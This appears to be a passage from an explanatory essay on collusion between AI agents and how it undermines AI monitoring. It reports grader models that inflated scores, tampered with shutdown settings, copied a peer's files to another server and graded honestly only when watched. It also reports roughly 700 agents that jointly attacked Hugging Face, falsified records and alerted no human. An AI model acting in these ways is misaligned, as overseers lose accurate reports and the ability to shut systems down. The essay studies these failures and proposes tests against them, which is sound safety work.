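| A patient agent and a Q-learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Much of this supports Drexler. Differences in aims, information and type of algorithm all weakened collusion, and with five sellers it almost disappeared. But three agents kept prices higher than two did, so adding a participant does not always reduce collusion. A difference in model size did not reduce it either, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. A company that uses a small model to monitor a larger one of the same kind shouldn't assume that the two are different enough to prevent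 collusion.

Keppo and colleagues also cite some evidence from real markets, where Assad and colleagues (2024) found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. Language models can also cooperate on more than price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which simulated firms run by language models divided up the markets for several products without communicating directly. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) studied nine language models and found that reading the agents' reasoning is not enough on its own to guard against such collusion.

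Collusion between pricing agents differs from a monitor betraying its overseers. High prices harm customers but serve the firm the agent works for, and the pricing agents were instructed to pursue profit, whereas a monitor that stays silent goes against its instructions. The threat of retaliation that keeps prices up is also missing. A shop that undercuts its rival will have to keep competing with it, but a monitor that reports a violation may get the violator shut down before it can retaliate. Instructions against collusion may also help, since Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to them.

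### Graders that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study, tested a situation closer to monitoring. Researchers gave a model jobs such as grading another model's work, where a low score would lead to the other model's shutdown. They told the grader about its past dealings with the other model but never asked it to protect that model.

All eight models in the study sometimes acted to protect a peer model. According to Fortune (2026), they inflated scores to keep the peer above the threshold, tampered with shutdown settings or copied the peer's files to another server. Some graded accurately only when they believed people were watching. The models protected peers that had cooperated in the past more often, at rates of up to 99%, but they also protected uncooperative ones.

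The grader in these experiments is a kind of monitor, and its failure is an example of the risk shown by the arithmetic. A company with three such graders could get three inflated scores. The models also protected themselves more when a peer was present, which suggests that studying models one at a time could underestimate the problem.

The experiments don't show that the models had made a deal. The peer offered nothing and did nothing, and the grader had nothing evident to gain. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models may have copied human patterns of protecting others, or may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". They also raised the possibility of something like solidarity among AI systems.

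In a later experiment, researchers replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Four models protected the person about as often as they had protected an AI system. The models seem to have been reluctant to harm whoever depended on the score, rather than loyal to AI systems in particular.

A monitor that misreports to save another system from shutdown has a kinder motive than one plotting to gain power, but it could leave people just as badly informed. Developers could address this by asking a model to assess the work without telling it what will happen to the system that did it, and leaving the decision about shutdown to someone else. This would do little against a plot, because a monitor that had agreed to help a violator could still recognise the violation and ignore it.

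### When working agents found one another

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a rare example of large-scale cooperation that nobody had arranged. They met most of the conditions that Drexler says make collusion easier. About 95% were copies of one model, and some had the same task. They could exchange messages freely, see one another's results and build up a history over several days. The large number of agents was no safeguard, because the attack could succeed without all of them taking part.

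The agents also worked on how to trust one another. METR describes an agent that had promised to run an experiment likely to ruin its own task and then tried to delay. Another agent urged it to honour the commitment, and the first agent appears to have gone ahead. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents signed a total of 429 messages so that others could check who had sent them.

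The agents often coordinated poorly. One invited objections to a risky proposal, allowed only about 40 seconds for replies, and took silence as consent. Others overwrote one another's work. Still, roughly 700 agents joined the attack, and none alerted a human. If each had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that all 700 stayed silent would have been less than one in a thousand. Either each agent was extremely unlikely to raise the alarm, or their decisions were not independent. Both are plausible for copies of one model reading the same messages.

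The agents cooperated against the interests of the company running them, so this counts as collusion. It is weaker evidence about how AI monitors would behave, because the agents were told to solve hacking tasks and nobody had asked them to watch one another. In the cases METR saw, the reasons the agents gave for falsifying records concerned the automated scorer they expected, not human overseers. An agent clearly instructed to report violations might have behaved differently.

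Researchers could test this by simulating the incident and having both copies of the agents' model and models from other developers act as monitors. If the copies reported far fewer violations than the other models despite being equally good at recognising them, a company would have good reason not to let a model monitor copies of itself. If every monitor reported reliably, even after long contact with the agents, the silence of those 700 agents would be weaker evidence of how monitors behave.
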